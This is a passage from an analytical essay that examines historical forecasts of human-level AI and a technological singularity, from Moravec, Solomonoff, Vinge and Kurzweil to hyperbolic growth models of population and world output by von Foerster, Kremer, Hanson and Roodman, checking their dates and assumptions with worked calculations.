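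In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10 trillion calculations a second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach this speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. Ten years later, in "When will computer hardware match the human brain?", he compared the retina with robot vision programs and estimated that matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second. The whole brain is roughly 100,000 times as large, so he raised his estimate for the brain to 100 trillion. He predicted that cheap machines would have this power in the 2020s.

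When a trend is exponential, errors in estimating the brain's computing power have a surprisingly small effect on such dates. If prices fall tenfold every five years, an estimate that is ten times too low makes the predicted date only five years too early. The date depends much more on whether the trend continues. In the first forecast, for example, the boom Moravec assumed brought the date forward by five years.

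However, these dates are for hardware, and a fast computer also needs the right program to be intelligent. Moravec expected the software to follow. He argued that intelligence can't be extremely hard to construct, because octopuses and vertebrates evolved large brains independently. He also argued that more computing power would let researchers try many crude methods and improve the ones that worked, as early aircraft builders did once they had strong enough engines. These arguments suggest that the software is possible, but not that it would arrive within a few years of the hardware. Nick Bostrom's 1998 paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* treated software as a separate question. It considered how soon neuroscience might reveal enough about the brain's methods to copy them, and argued for expecting superhuman AI in the first third of the twenty-first century.

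### Solomonoff buys researchers

Good had compared his machine with a single person. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) avoids this weakness by comparing machines with the whole community of computer scientists. Its model starts when computers already match that community's research ability, and it assumes that people then spend a fixed sum every year on more machine researchers.

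Let c be the size of the research community, with 1 for its size at the start, and let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start. R is the yearly budget. R = 1 means that a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research ability as the whole human community has. The model has two equations:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

The first says that the community grows faster as computing gets cheaper. According to the second, computing improves faster as the community grows. Solomonoff set A at (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173, so that a community of constant size 1 doubles the computing power per dollar every four years. Together, the equations give x = 1 + A(c² − 1)/2R, and therefore

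dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2.

Once c is large, the c² term dominates and growth is hyperbolic. The community reaches infinite size after 4.6 years if R is 1, after 11.1 years if R is 0.1, and after 21.5 years if R is 0.01. Solving the equation exactly gives about a tenth of a year less in each case. A budget a hundred times smaller delays this point by only seventeen years, because most of the growth comes from falling prices.

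To find a date, Solomonoff guessed that hardware equivalent to one human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, more than enough to match the several thousand people who were advancing computer science, would have cost $100 billion. If the price halved every four years, the same machines would cost about $100 million in 2025. Spending another $10 million a year makes R equal to 0.1, so the formula reaches infinity around 2036.

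Solomonoff did not take that date literally. He wrote that "infinity is a bit high" and expected a community at least a hundred times the original size. The equations would break down when computing stopped getting cheaper, and he admitted that his confidence in undiscovered technologies was only faith based on past performance. Ord's objections to the simpler version of the model, that Moore's law has required growing labour and that manufacturing takes time, also apply here.

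The hardware calculation also depends on someone knowing how to program the machines. Solomonoff thought this required a general theory of problem solving, which could take anywhere from 1 to 50 years, with 2 to 25 much more likely. This range was a guess, and his mathematics describes what would happen after this step, which was the hardest. He attributed slow progress to the commercial success of expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules in a narrow field, which was drawing students away from general theory. Adding up all his stages puts the final one anywhere from the 2010s to the 2070s, and most of that spread comes from uncertainty about when the theory would be found.

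### Vinge's essays

Vinge gave the explosion its present name in a 1983 essay, where he wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach "a kind of singularity", as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. Good had already warned in a 1959 paper that the explosion could lead to a utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled it. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) nevertheless traces the warning of human extinction to Vinge's passage, which it quotes.

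Vinge's 1993 essay describes four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks might "wake up" together with their users, people might become closely linked to computers, or biologists might improve the human brain. Vinge thought the second and third routes, which he called intelligence amplification, could well be easier than pure AI because they start from minds that already work.

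Vinge took the variety of routes as another reason for confidence. If each of the four had an independent 30 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 76 percent. But Vinge also wrote that the first three largely depend on better hardware, and in notes from 2003, printed in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), he added that the fourth depends on it indirectly. A halt in hardware progress could therefore block all four, so the chance that at least one succeeds could be much lower than 76 percent.

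Vinge based his date largely on the same trend. Someone had pointed out to him that, for thirty years, AI enthusiasts had been promising success within thirty years. To avoid a deadline that moves with the calendar, he wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. This is easier to check than "within thirty years", although he gave no probability or calculation for either end of the range. In 2003 he still thought the range was reasonable.

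Vinge argued by analogy that a runaway would follow. People can test ideas in their heads thousands of times faster than natural selection can test them through the survival and death of animals. He reasoned that minds able to run such simulations much faster would leave people as far behind as people have left other animals. He also argued that nobody could prevent this, because the military and economic advantages of automation are so great that a country banning it would only let others get there first. A lasting international ban that rivals obeyed would count against this argument.

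Vinge named several signs to look for as the Singularity approached:

- Automation would replace higher and higher-level jobs, until truly productive work was the domain of a small elite.
- New ideas would spread faster, and even radical ones would quickly become commonplace. In the 1960s his own science-fiction ideas had taken decades to catch on, but by 1993 the delay seemed more like eighteen months.
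- People in other creative fields would share the trouble of science-fiction writers, who found that careful extrapolation soon led to a future they couldn't describe.

None of these signs has a threshold, and all could appear without superhuman intelligence. Ordinary software can replace skilled workers, and Vinge admitted that ideas might only seem to spread faster because his imagination was failing with age.

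He was more specific about a world without a Singularity. He thought the Singularity might never come if the philosopher John Searle or the physicist Roger Penrose was right that computation cannot produce a mind, or if single neurons compute far more than most researchers thought. In that case, he expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s, because people would be unable to automate the design work needed for further improvements. At a 1992 workshop he described, some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's computing power, while others suspected a factor of ten billion. At Moravec's old rate of tenfold every five years, those gaps would close by about 2007 and 2042. Even the larger gap would delay the Singularity by only a few decades unless the trend failed.

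By 2003, Vinge thought he had missed the strongest objection, which was that people might have the hardware but never learn to organise it. He proposed a half-joking law that the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the power of the hardware, so exponential progress in hardware would produce only steady progress in software. To see whether this was happening, he advised watching how well people managed large software projects and how well they applied methods from biology to large networks and parallel computers.

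## How did Kurzweil arrive at 2029 and 2045?

Ray Kurzweil dated human-level AI to 2029 by estimating when $1,000 would buy as much computing power as a human brain has, then allowing about ten more years for software. For the Singularity, he extended the trend in computing power per dollar until the computers made in a single year would be a billion times as powerful as all human brains together, which gave 2045. Moravec had already dated human-level hardware in a similar way. Kurzweil added a general law to explain why the trend would continue, and published enough figures for others to redo the calculation.

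Kurzweil gave the 2029 date in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and the 2045 date in *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005). He kept both in *The Singularity Is Nearer* in 2024.

### The law of accelerating returns

The essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) gives the mathematics. Under this law, an evolutionary process speeds up because each stage supplies better methods for producing the next. Success also attracts resources, so the growth rate itself rises. Kurzweil applied the law to living things and to technology, which he saw as a continuation of biological evolution.

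For computers, let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, W the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and N the amount people spend on them. With a and b as constants, his assumptions are:

V = aW

dW/dt = bNV

V grows exponentially if spending is constant, and double exponentially if spending grows exponentially. Kurzweil's printed solution has t² in the exponent, which is not a double exponential, but his equations do lead to one. He noted that even a double exponential never reaches infinity. He uses "Singularity" as a metaphor for change too fast for unenhanced people to follow.

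The argument depends mostly on the second equation, in which knowledge grows in proportion to the computing power in use, however hard the remaining discoveries are. The equation also leaves out the engineers. Double exponential growth further requires spending to grow exponentially throughout the forecast period. Once spending levels off, the equations give ordinary exponential growth again.

### A straight line through history

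Kurzweil thought the acceleration had begun with life. The first cells took billions of years to evolve, the body plans of the Cambrian explosion tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* hundreds of thousands. By AD 1000 a major technical change took a century or two, and by 2000 only a few years. He estimated that the rate of progress was doubling every decade, and concluded that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. A constant doubling time of ten years gives about 14,800, but his figure is higher because he assumed that the doubling would speed up. Neither figure can be checked, because there is no unit for measuring a "year of progress".

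In the 2005 book, Kurzweil took key events from fifteen lists and plotted the age of each event against the wait until the next. On logarithmic scales the points lay close to a straight line. Many of the lists came from Theodore Modis, who had treated the spacing of milestones as a measure of growing complexity in a 2002 paper and fitted both an exponential and a logistic (S-shaped) curve. Modis preferred the logistic curve and drew the opposite conclusion to Kurzweil, that change had already reached its maximum rate and would slow down.

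Both forecasts depend on which events the compilers chose. Suppose someone picks events from a billion, 100 million and 10 million years ago, and so on, each a tenth as old as the one before. The wait after each event is then 90 percent of its age, and the points fall exactly on a straight line whatever the events are. People know more about recent history and find more of it important, so they tend to produce lists of this kind. Kurzweil used fifteen lists to show that his own selection had not produced the pattern, but their compilers can all share a bias towards the recent past.

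The line also does not help to find a date. If each wait is a fixed fraction of the time before the present, the waits shrink to zero at the present, which is whatever year the compiler counts back from. A compiler in 1900 could have drawn a similar line that ended in 1900. The dates 2029 and 2045 therefore have to come from the computing data alone.

### The price of a calculation

For the 2001 essay, Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. The doubling time was three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and about one year by the time he was writing. He fitted this formula, where C is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys in year y:

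C = 10^(6 × 3.4^((y − 1900)/100) − 11)

He estimated the brain's capacity at 100 billion neurons × 1,000 connections each × 200 calculations per second, or 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. The formula reaches that number late in 2023. It also reproduces his other dates: the capacity of one brain for one cent around 2037, and that of ten billion brains for $1,000 around 2049 and for one cent around 2059.

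Modis argued that growth of this kind eventually levels off. Kurzweil agreed that each technology follows an S-curve, and he expected Moore's law to end by 2019 at the latest. But computing had already moved from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits, and he thought a sixth technology, probably three-dimensional circuits made of carbon nanotubes, would take over in time. This history answers the objection that computing will stop improving when one kind of chip reaches its limit. But it doesn't show that the next technology will be ready by then or improve as fast, so growth across the whole series of S-curves could still level off.

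The 2005 book has many more exponential plots. *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* objects that Kurzweil seems to have picked examples that fit his law and left out the many technologies that broke it. One of the trends plotted in the book, the growth of microprocessor clock speed, soon broke the law too. Clock speed was near 4 gigahertz in 2005 and had not doubled twenty years later, and chip makers turned to running many processors side by side. The cost of reading a human genome, however, fell by a factor of about 33,000 between the 2005 and 2024 books.

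Computing per dollar continued to improve quickly, but more slowly than Kurzweil had forecast. In the 2024 book, he reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after inflation, and concludes that the world has "kept on schedule". His 2001 formula gives a gain of about 220,000 times between 2005 and 2023, twenty times the gain he reports. *A singularity q + a* (Kurzweil, 2005) gives a simpler rule, a doubling about every year, which would have meant a gain of about 260,000 times. Computing per dollar actually doubled every 16 months, the pace he gives in 2024. Growth therefore remained exponential for two decades, which many critics would not have expected, but without the rising growth rate that distinguishes his law.

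### From one brain to 2029

By 2005 Kurzweil had other ways to estimate the brain's computing power. Moravec's analysis of the retina implied about 10¹⁴ calculations per second for the whole brain. Software that locates sounds needed about 10¹¹, and the brain regions that do this contain at least 0.1 percent of the brain's neurons, which also gave about 10¹⁴. A simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, which helps control movement, needed 10⁸, and scaling this up to the whole brain gave 10¹⁵. He used 10¹⁶ to be cautious. He thought that copying a particular person's mind might require simulating the inner workings of each neuron, which would take up to 10¹⁹ calculations per second.

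The last two figures differ by a factor of 1,000. Kurzweil calculated that an error of this size would delay the Singularity by only about eight years. At other rates of improvement the delay is longer:

| How computing power per dollar grows | Brain needs 1,000 times more | A million times more | A billion times more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's accelerating curve (2005) | 8 years | 15 years | 21 years |
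| Doubles every year | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years |
| Doubles every 16 months | 13 years | 27 years | 40 years |
| Doubles every two years | 20 years | 40 years | 60 years |

At the pace he reports in 2024, a thousandfold error costs 13 years instead of eight, and the dates themselves move too.

A chart in Kurzweil's 2005 book shows $1,000 buying 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2025. Specialised chips could bring that forward by about eight years, and idle computers on the internet could supply more power, so he settled on "around 2020". He wrote that the software would take about a decade longer, which leads to the end of the 2020s. He based that decade on his view of how fast neuroscientists were learning to copy the brain's methods, not on a formula.

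An 11,200-fold gain on the formula's value for 2005 gives about 5 × 10¹⁴ in 2023. At 16 months per doubling, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ around 2029, about nine years later than Kurzweil predicted. This is a rough estimate, since his two books may not count calculations in the same way. His forecast for supercomputers was much more accurate. He expected them to reach 10¹⁶ early in the 2010s, and Japan's K computer did so in 2011. Nobody thought the K computer was as intelligent as a person, so matching the estimate for the brain was not enough to produce human-level intelligence. Kurzweil had already written in 2001 that hardware capacity was "necessary but not sufficient".

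### From 2029 to 2045

One cheap artificial brain would not transform civilisation, so Kurzweil needed a larger threshold for the Singularity. In *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), the research group AI Impacts set out his argument as a series of steps. With his figures, it runs as follows:

- Ten billion people with 10¹⁶ calculations per second each have 10²⁶ in total.
- In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ calculations per second, or perhaps 10²⁰ with specialised chips and borrowed capacity.
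- The world spends $1 trillion a year on computers, a billion times $1,000. Each year's new machines therefore add between 10²⁶ and 10²⁹, or between one and 1,000 times the capacity of humanity.
- By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10²⁶. A year's new machines add 10³⁵, a billion times the capacity of humanity.

Kurzweil judged that the change in the early 2030s would not yet be profound enough to call a Singularity, but that the change in the mid-2040s would be. He gave no reason for choosing a billion. AI Impacts pointed out that it is unclear why machines that match all of humanity would not already cause a profound disruption. A billion might be a level by which something drastic should have happened, but it doesn't identify the year in which it will.

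The date 2045 also depends on starting from the higher figure, 10²⁹ in about 2030, which assumes that the favourable extras work. Computing then has to improve another millionfold, which takes 15 years on Kurzweil's curve. From the lower figure, it has to improve a billionfold, which takes about 21 years and moves the date to around 2051.

At the slower pace of recent years, 2045 is much too early. Going from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁶ calculations per second for $1,000 takes 33 doublings, or 44 years at 16 months each. If the first level comes in 2029, the second comes around 2073. In 2024 Kurzweil kept the date but described a smaller change, in which people extend their minds "many millions-fold" by 2045. Even a threshold a thousand times lower would bring the date forward by only 13 years, to 2060. Kurzweil also argues, in remarks collected in *Ray Kurzweil*, a web page of updates on his views, that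 better software multiplies the gains from hardware. More efficient programs would need less hardware, so 2045 might still be achievable. However, the 2005 calculation of that date counted only hardware, so anyone who adds software gains now has to measure them and work out a new date.

### The complexity brake

For the software, Kurzweil argued that knowledge of the brain was also growing exponentially. He wrote in 2005 that the resolution of brain scanners and the size of scan databases were doubling every year, and that working models of brain regions soon followed the data. He called it "conservative" to expect effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s.

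Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves attacked this step in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, lists three possible sources of human-level software: a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains without understanding them, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves expected none of them by 2045, mainly because of what they called the complexity brake. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more". Closer study keeps revealing more variation between neurons, which also has to be explained.

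If they were right, better scanners would produce exponentially more data but not exponentially more understanding. Kurzweil had measured the growth in data and inferred the growth in understanding from it. AI Impacts found the same gap in his treatment of software. His argument implies that software will develop fast, but he never expressed its progress in years or compared it with hardware progress.

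Kurzweil answered in the same magazine that the brain cannot be as complicated as Allen believed, because its design has to fit into the genome. After compression, the human genome holds about 50 million bytes, and roughly half of this concerns the brain. Much of the brain must therefore consist of repeated patterns, with differences that arise from chance and learning. This is a good argument against the idea that each of the brain's trillions of connections needs its own explanation, but it gives little indication of how long explaining the brain will take. A short program can be very hard to decipher, and the genome's instructions work only inside a living cell, in a body that then learns for years.

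AI advanced along a path that neither of them had considered the most likely. Neuroscientists still have no working model of the whole brain, so the complexity brake has held so far and Kurzweil's forecast for the mid-2020s failed. But companies trained large neural networks on enormous amounts of text and got systems that write, program and reason without anyone first explaining the brain. This was closest to the third source, building something from scratch. Kurzweil had mentioned that approach too, although he considered copying the brain "the most compelling scenario". In 2001 he predicted that within the 2010s computers would be able to read and understand documents, and that people could then have them read all the world's literature.

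The history of these networks also weakens the objection that better hardware does not supply software. In 1964 Frank Rosenblatt, who had built an early single-layer neural network, told Kurzweil that adding layers would overcome its limits. Rosenblatt died in 1971 without having tried it, and networks with many layers did not become practical for decades. Kurzweil calculates that computing power per dollar rose 2.8 billionfold between 1969 and 2016. Cheaper hardware made Rosenblatt's idea work, much as Moravec had expected, but this does not explain why software should lag hardware by ten years.

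### How Kurzweil's predictions scored

*The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains long lists of predictions for 2009 and 2019. In a 2010 report, Kurzweil graded 147 of the predictions for 2009 and counted 127 of them, or 86 percent, as correct. He judged 115 of these entirely correct and the other 12 "essentially correct" because he expected those to come true within a year or two. Of the remaining 20, he called 17 partially correct and three wrong.

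Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, reported an independent check he had organised in *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013). He divided Kurzweil's forecast for 2009 into 172 predictions. Nine volunteers rated them on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle, but only one rated all 172. A second group, recruited through a volunteering website, worked separately and gave much harsher ratings. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 predictions for 2019. In his call for volunteers, *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, he told graders to ignore the effects of the pandemic. Thirty-four people took part, 24 of whom rated every prediction. Slashdot summarised the result in *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*

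| Predictions for | Graders | Number of predictions | True or weakly true | Cannot decide | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil | 147 | 86% | – | 14%, mostly "partially correct" |
| 2009 | 9 volunteers | 172 | 42% | about 12% | 46% |
| 2009 | Website volunteers | 172 | 30% | about 13% | 57% |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers | 105 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

Vague wording explains part of the gap. Readers who commented on the first grading suspected that Kurzweil calls a technology "common" once people can buy it, while most graders expect to see it around them. He had also counted a processor with several cores as several computers. But vagueness cannot explain the whole gap, because even if every "cannot decide" from the nine volunteers were counted as "true", the score would rise only to about 54 percent.

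The count also depends on how a grader divides the text into predictions. If four predictions require the same invention and it fails to appear, the grader can record one error or four. Kurzweil also gave himself partial credit for 12 predictions that he expected to come true soon. Without that credit, his own score would be 78 percent. He also had an interest in a good score. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* noted that his ventures, including a "university" that charged $15,000 for a nine-day course, depended on the credibility of his vision.

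Some predictions were already true, or nearly so, when he made them. For 2019 he predicted that people would recognise that the brain has many specialised regions, which neuroscientists had known for generations. For 2009 he wrongly predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but he earned a separate point for predicting that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong told the 2019 graders to ignore how trivial a prediction was. Easy predictions therefore raised the independent scores as well as Kurzweil's own, and 42 percent may overstate his foresight.

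Nobody knows what score would be good, because no one has graded a similar list by another forecaster from 1999. Armstrong considered even 30 percent far better than chance, given how specific many of the predictions were. Kurzweil tended to expect too much of new hardware and of virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images that could pass for a person in the room. One reader found that his software predictions were generally much better and that several, including live captions and speech translation, came true only shortly before 2019. This is mildly encouraging for his 2029 prediction, which is mainly about software.

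### The 2029 prediction in late 2026

In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) records a stake of $20,000, which will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to Kurzweil's foundation if Kurzweil wins. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet.

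Their test is much harder than Turing's five-minute version. Under the rules in *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002), three judges each spend two hours in typed conversation with the computer and with each of three people. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and the judges must also rank it at least as human as two of the three people.

No report of a winner had appeared by early December 2026, so the bet still seems to be open. Forecasters leaned towards Kurzweil in 2025. Those on the site Metaculus gave an 85 percent chance of a yes to Barnett's (2020) question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. Traders in Manifold's market *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* put the chance of an official Kurzweil victory at 60 percent. An official victory also requires someone to organise the sessions in time.

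Kurzweil has kept his 2029 date for human-level AI. At a San Francisco conference in April 2026, he said that it would certainly arrive by 2029 at the latest, though he admitted that its definition can be vague, as Lee (이) (2026) reported in *2032년 이후 노화로 죽지 않는 시대 온다…AI로 수명 되돌려*. He still held to 2029 in September, according to itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*. But he has pushed back his date for defeating ageing. In 2016 he expected medicine to add a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year from 2029, and in April 2026 he gave 2032.

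The bet may not settle whether human-level AI has arrived. Kurzweil notes that a machine would have to hide its abilities to pass, since judges would recognize a "person" who instantly solves any mathematical problem as a machine. A system could therefore surpass people at most intellectual work and still fail because nobody had trained it to seem ordinary. Another could pass six hours of conversation but be unable to do a job that takes a month. If Kapor wins, the prediction Kurzweil agreed to in writing will have failed, but finding out whether machines can do the full range of human intellectual work will require testing them on that work.

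## Does the long history of growth point to a singularity?

In 1960 three researchers published a formula under which the world's population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and the population is a little over eight billion. But the formula described a real pattern. For thousands of years population and economic output tended to grow faster as they became larger, and several later curves fitted to this record also reach infinity in the twenty-first century. Population stopped following its curve in the 1990s, however, and the world economy has grown more slowly in recent decades than the best-known curve for output implies. Whether growth will speed up again may depend on whether AI can do the work that used to require more people.

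### The doomsday equation

In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) started from a weakness of exponential models of population, which treat people as if they had no effect on one another. If two villages each grow by 1 percent a year, their combined population also grows by 1 percent. But people compete for resources and copy each other's inventions, so the growth rate should depend on population size.

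The simplest equation of this kind makes the growth rate proportional to the population N, with C as a constant:

dN/dt = N²/C

Growth is hyperbolic when a population N follows the equation dN/dt = N²/C, where C is a constant. Dividing both sides by −N² shows that 1/N falls by 1/C every year, so it reaches zero in some year T. The solution is N = C/(T − t), which has a finite-time singularity in year T. The growth rate is N/C, which equals 1/(T − t). Under this equation, a population now growing by 2 percent a year would become infinite in 50 years, and one growing by 5 percent would do so in 20.

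Von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a slightly more general equation to 24 estimates of world population up to 1958. The result was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

with a margin of about five and a half years on the date. The exponent is so close to 1 that the simple equation is almost exact. The decimal .87 corresponds to 13 November, which was von Foerster's birthday, so the exact day was a joke. He did not expect infinity either, and Time magazine reported his prediction that people would be "squeezed to death" instead of starving. For the day before doomsday, the formula gives about 62 trillion people, each with some 2.4 square metres of land.

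| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |
| 2023 | 47 | 8.1 |

For more than thirty years, the formula's figures for world population were too low. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists his 1987 note in *Science*, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms found in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway between the formula's publication and its predicted doomsday. Soon afterwards, the formula's figures overtook the real ones.

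The formula's failure could be seen in the growth rate by the mid-1980s, about ten years before it showed in the total population. World population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year around 1970. In the formula, growth reaches that rate in about 1980 and keeps rising, to 3.7 percent in 2000 and 14 percent in 2020. Between 1974 and 1987, population actually grew by about 1.7 percent a year, while the formula required 2.2 percent. The total stayed above the formula's curve only because it had started above it.

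### More people, more ideas, more food

The economist Michael Kremer explained in 1993 why population might have followed such a curve for so long. In his account, a larger population has more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food supports a larger population. Ten times as many people can have about ten times as many ideas, and everyone benefits from all of them because any number of people can use an idea at once, unlike a field or a plough.

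A simple version of the argument leads directly to the doomsday equation. Let output be Y = A·Nᵃ, where A is the level of technology and a is less than 1 because the amount of land is fixed. Two assumptions complete the model:

- People live at subsistence, so output per person, Y/N, stays constant. This means that A must grow in proportion to N¹⁻ᵃ, or 1 − a times as fast as the population in percentage terms.
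- Each person contributes equally to progress, so technology grows at the rate gN, where g is a constant.

Together they give a population growth rate of gN/(1 − a). That is dN/dt = N²/C again, with C = (1 − a)/g.

Besides the worldwide totals, Kremer compared five regions that had been cut off from one another since the end of the last ice age. Their order by technology in 1500 exactly matched their order by population in 10,000 BCE. If the two were unrelated, the chance of a perfect match would be 1 in 120. But the regions with more people also had more land and a wider choice of plants and animals to domesticate, which could have helped technology in other ways. Five cases are too few to separate these causes.

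The loop depends on people turning extra income into more children. In the richest countries this stopped around 1880, when families began to have fewer children as they became wealthier. The rest of the world followed, and the global average fell from 5.0 children per woman in the early 1950s to 2.5 in the late 2010s. Economic growth can still produce more ideas by paying for schools and laboratories, but no longer by increasing the number of people. The formula from 1960 had no term for family size, so it could not have predicted this change.

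### Later curves and their dates

Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, looked for the same pattern in world output since the year 0, the Dow Jones index extended back to 1790, and several other share indices. They found that all had grown faster than exponentially, and dated the singularity to 2052, give or take ten years.

This date is less certain than the agreement between the series suggests. With a simple curve, the best fits were 2078 for population, 2068 for the Dow Jones and 2067 for the S&P index. Johansen and Sornette thought the data were too noisy to determine the date reliably, so they added oscillations that become faster as the singularity approaches. These make the curve more flexible, so a closer fit is weak evidence that the oscillations are real. For population, they also tried setting the date in advance to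 2030, 2040 and 2050, and all three curves captured the acceleration.

They knew that population growth had peaked around 1970, and took this as a sign that the transition had begun. In their view, singularities never occur in nature but "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". This makes their prediction hard to refute, because a boom, a collapse and a levelling-off would all be changes of regime, and they allow the change to begin eighty years before the predicted date.

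Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, did without a finite-time singularity. He described the history of world output as three periods of exponential growth, each more than a hundred times faster than the one before:

| Period | Time for output to double | When it became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BCE |
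| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The date for industry is so late because Hanson's model allows for a very gradual transition from farming. His curve missed the data by an average of 1.7 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best hyperbolic curve, which reached infinity in 2004. If another transition comes with a similar jump in speed, output would double every one to two weeks. His estimates of when this might happen were mostly between 2067 and 2120. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson writes that the data "weakly" suggest a doubling time of days.

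Two earlier transitions are very little evidence for the size of the next, and so are three, if Hanson's comparison with the growth of animal brains counts. The forecast also depends on how Hanson combined the growth periods. When he simply added four exponential curves, the next doubling time could be anywhere from under three weeks to four years. He tested this simple sum and the version he preferred on data that stopped in 1900. The simple sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold, but his preferred version predicted 22-fold.

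The preferred version has also overestimated growth since then. Its figures imply that the world economy should have grown by about 5 percent a year between 2000 and 2020 and doubled in about 13 years. It actually took 19 years to double. Hanson's data include a rough allowance for improvements in the quality of goods, worth about 0.7 percentage points a year. Adding the same allowance to actual growth shortens the doubling time to about 16 years, which is still longer than predicted.

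### Roodman's alternative histories

David Roodman, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wanted a model that allows for accidents such as plagues and wars. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, took an outside view, forecasting from the record of past growth instead of from the details of today's economy. His data start in 10,000 BCE, with four million people living on $400 a year each, or $1.6 billion in total. They end in 2019 with $73.6 trillion. In the model, the growth rate of output Y is roughly

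sYᴮ + δ + random shocks

where s and B are constants and δ covers depreciation, such as lost skills and worn-out tools. If B is zero, growth is exponential on average. If B is above zero, the growth rate rises with size and the economy can reach infinity. Roodman's estimate for B was 0.55. When the economy doubles, its growth rate then rises by 46 percent, so the next doubling takes only about two thirds as long.

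In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) ran the model many times from the same starting point to produce alternative histories. One of twenty histories reaches infinity by 3000 BCE, and others have not done so by 5000 CE. When the model starts from the real economy of 2019, the median date for reaching infinity is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way, and the chance of never reaching it is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. That probability applies only to histories generated by the model, and Roodman noted that his ranges do not cover the possibility that the model's form is wrong. The technical paper appeared in an online archive in May 2026, but its text and data date from 2020, so the 2047 estimate does not take recent AI into account.

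Roodman also tested the model by fitting it only to the data before each date and comparing its forecasts with what happened. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of the simulated histories, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile. The last four observations, from 1990 onwards, were all low compared with the forecasts. The industrial revolution was therefore more abrupt than the earlier record implied, and recent growth has been slower and steadier. A smooth curve fitted to the whole record may not explain the causes of either deviation.

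The recent slowdown has pushed the predicted date back. When Roodman ended the series in 2000, the median year for reaching infinity was 2031, 31 years after the data ended. Adding another 19 years of data moved the median to 2047, 28 years after the data ended. With the economist Brad De Long's alternative historical estimates, also ended in 2000, the median was 2022.

The same method works worse for other quantities. For world population, the median date is 2175. For output per person, the typical simulated history reaches infinity before 6600 BCE, so the model cannot reproduce thousands of years of near-constant poverty followed by two centuries of rapid growth.

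### From singularity to peak

In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Victor Yakovenko (2025) re-examined population growth with data up to 2023. He plotted the reciprocal of population against time, which turns hyperbolic growth into a straight line. The data followed such a line from about 1700 to 2000. If extended, the line would reach zero in 2030, which corresponds to an infinite population. He attributed the hyperbolic growth to fossil fuels because population and the carbon dioxide in the air rose in proportion over those three centuries.

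Before 1700 the data followed a slower curve, which would have reached infinity in 3130. A forecaster in 1700 with perfect data and the right formula would therefore have missed the date implied by the later trend by more than a thousand years, because population growth was about to become four times as fast.

After 2000, the points for 1/N bend away from the line and stay above zero. Yakovenko described this with

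N = C/√((T − t)² + τ²)

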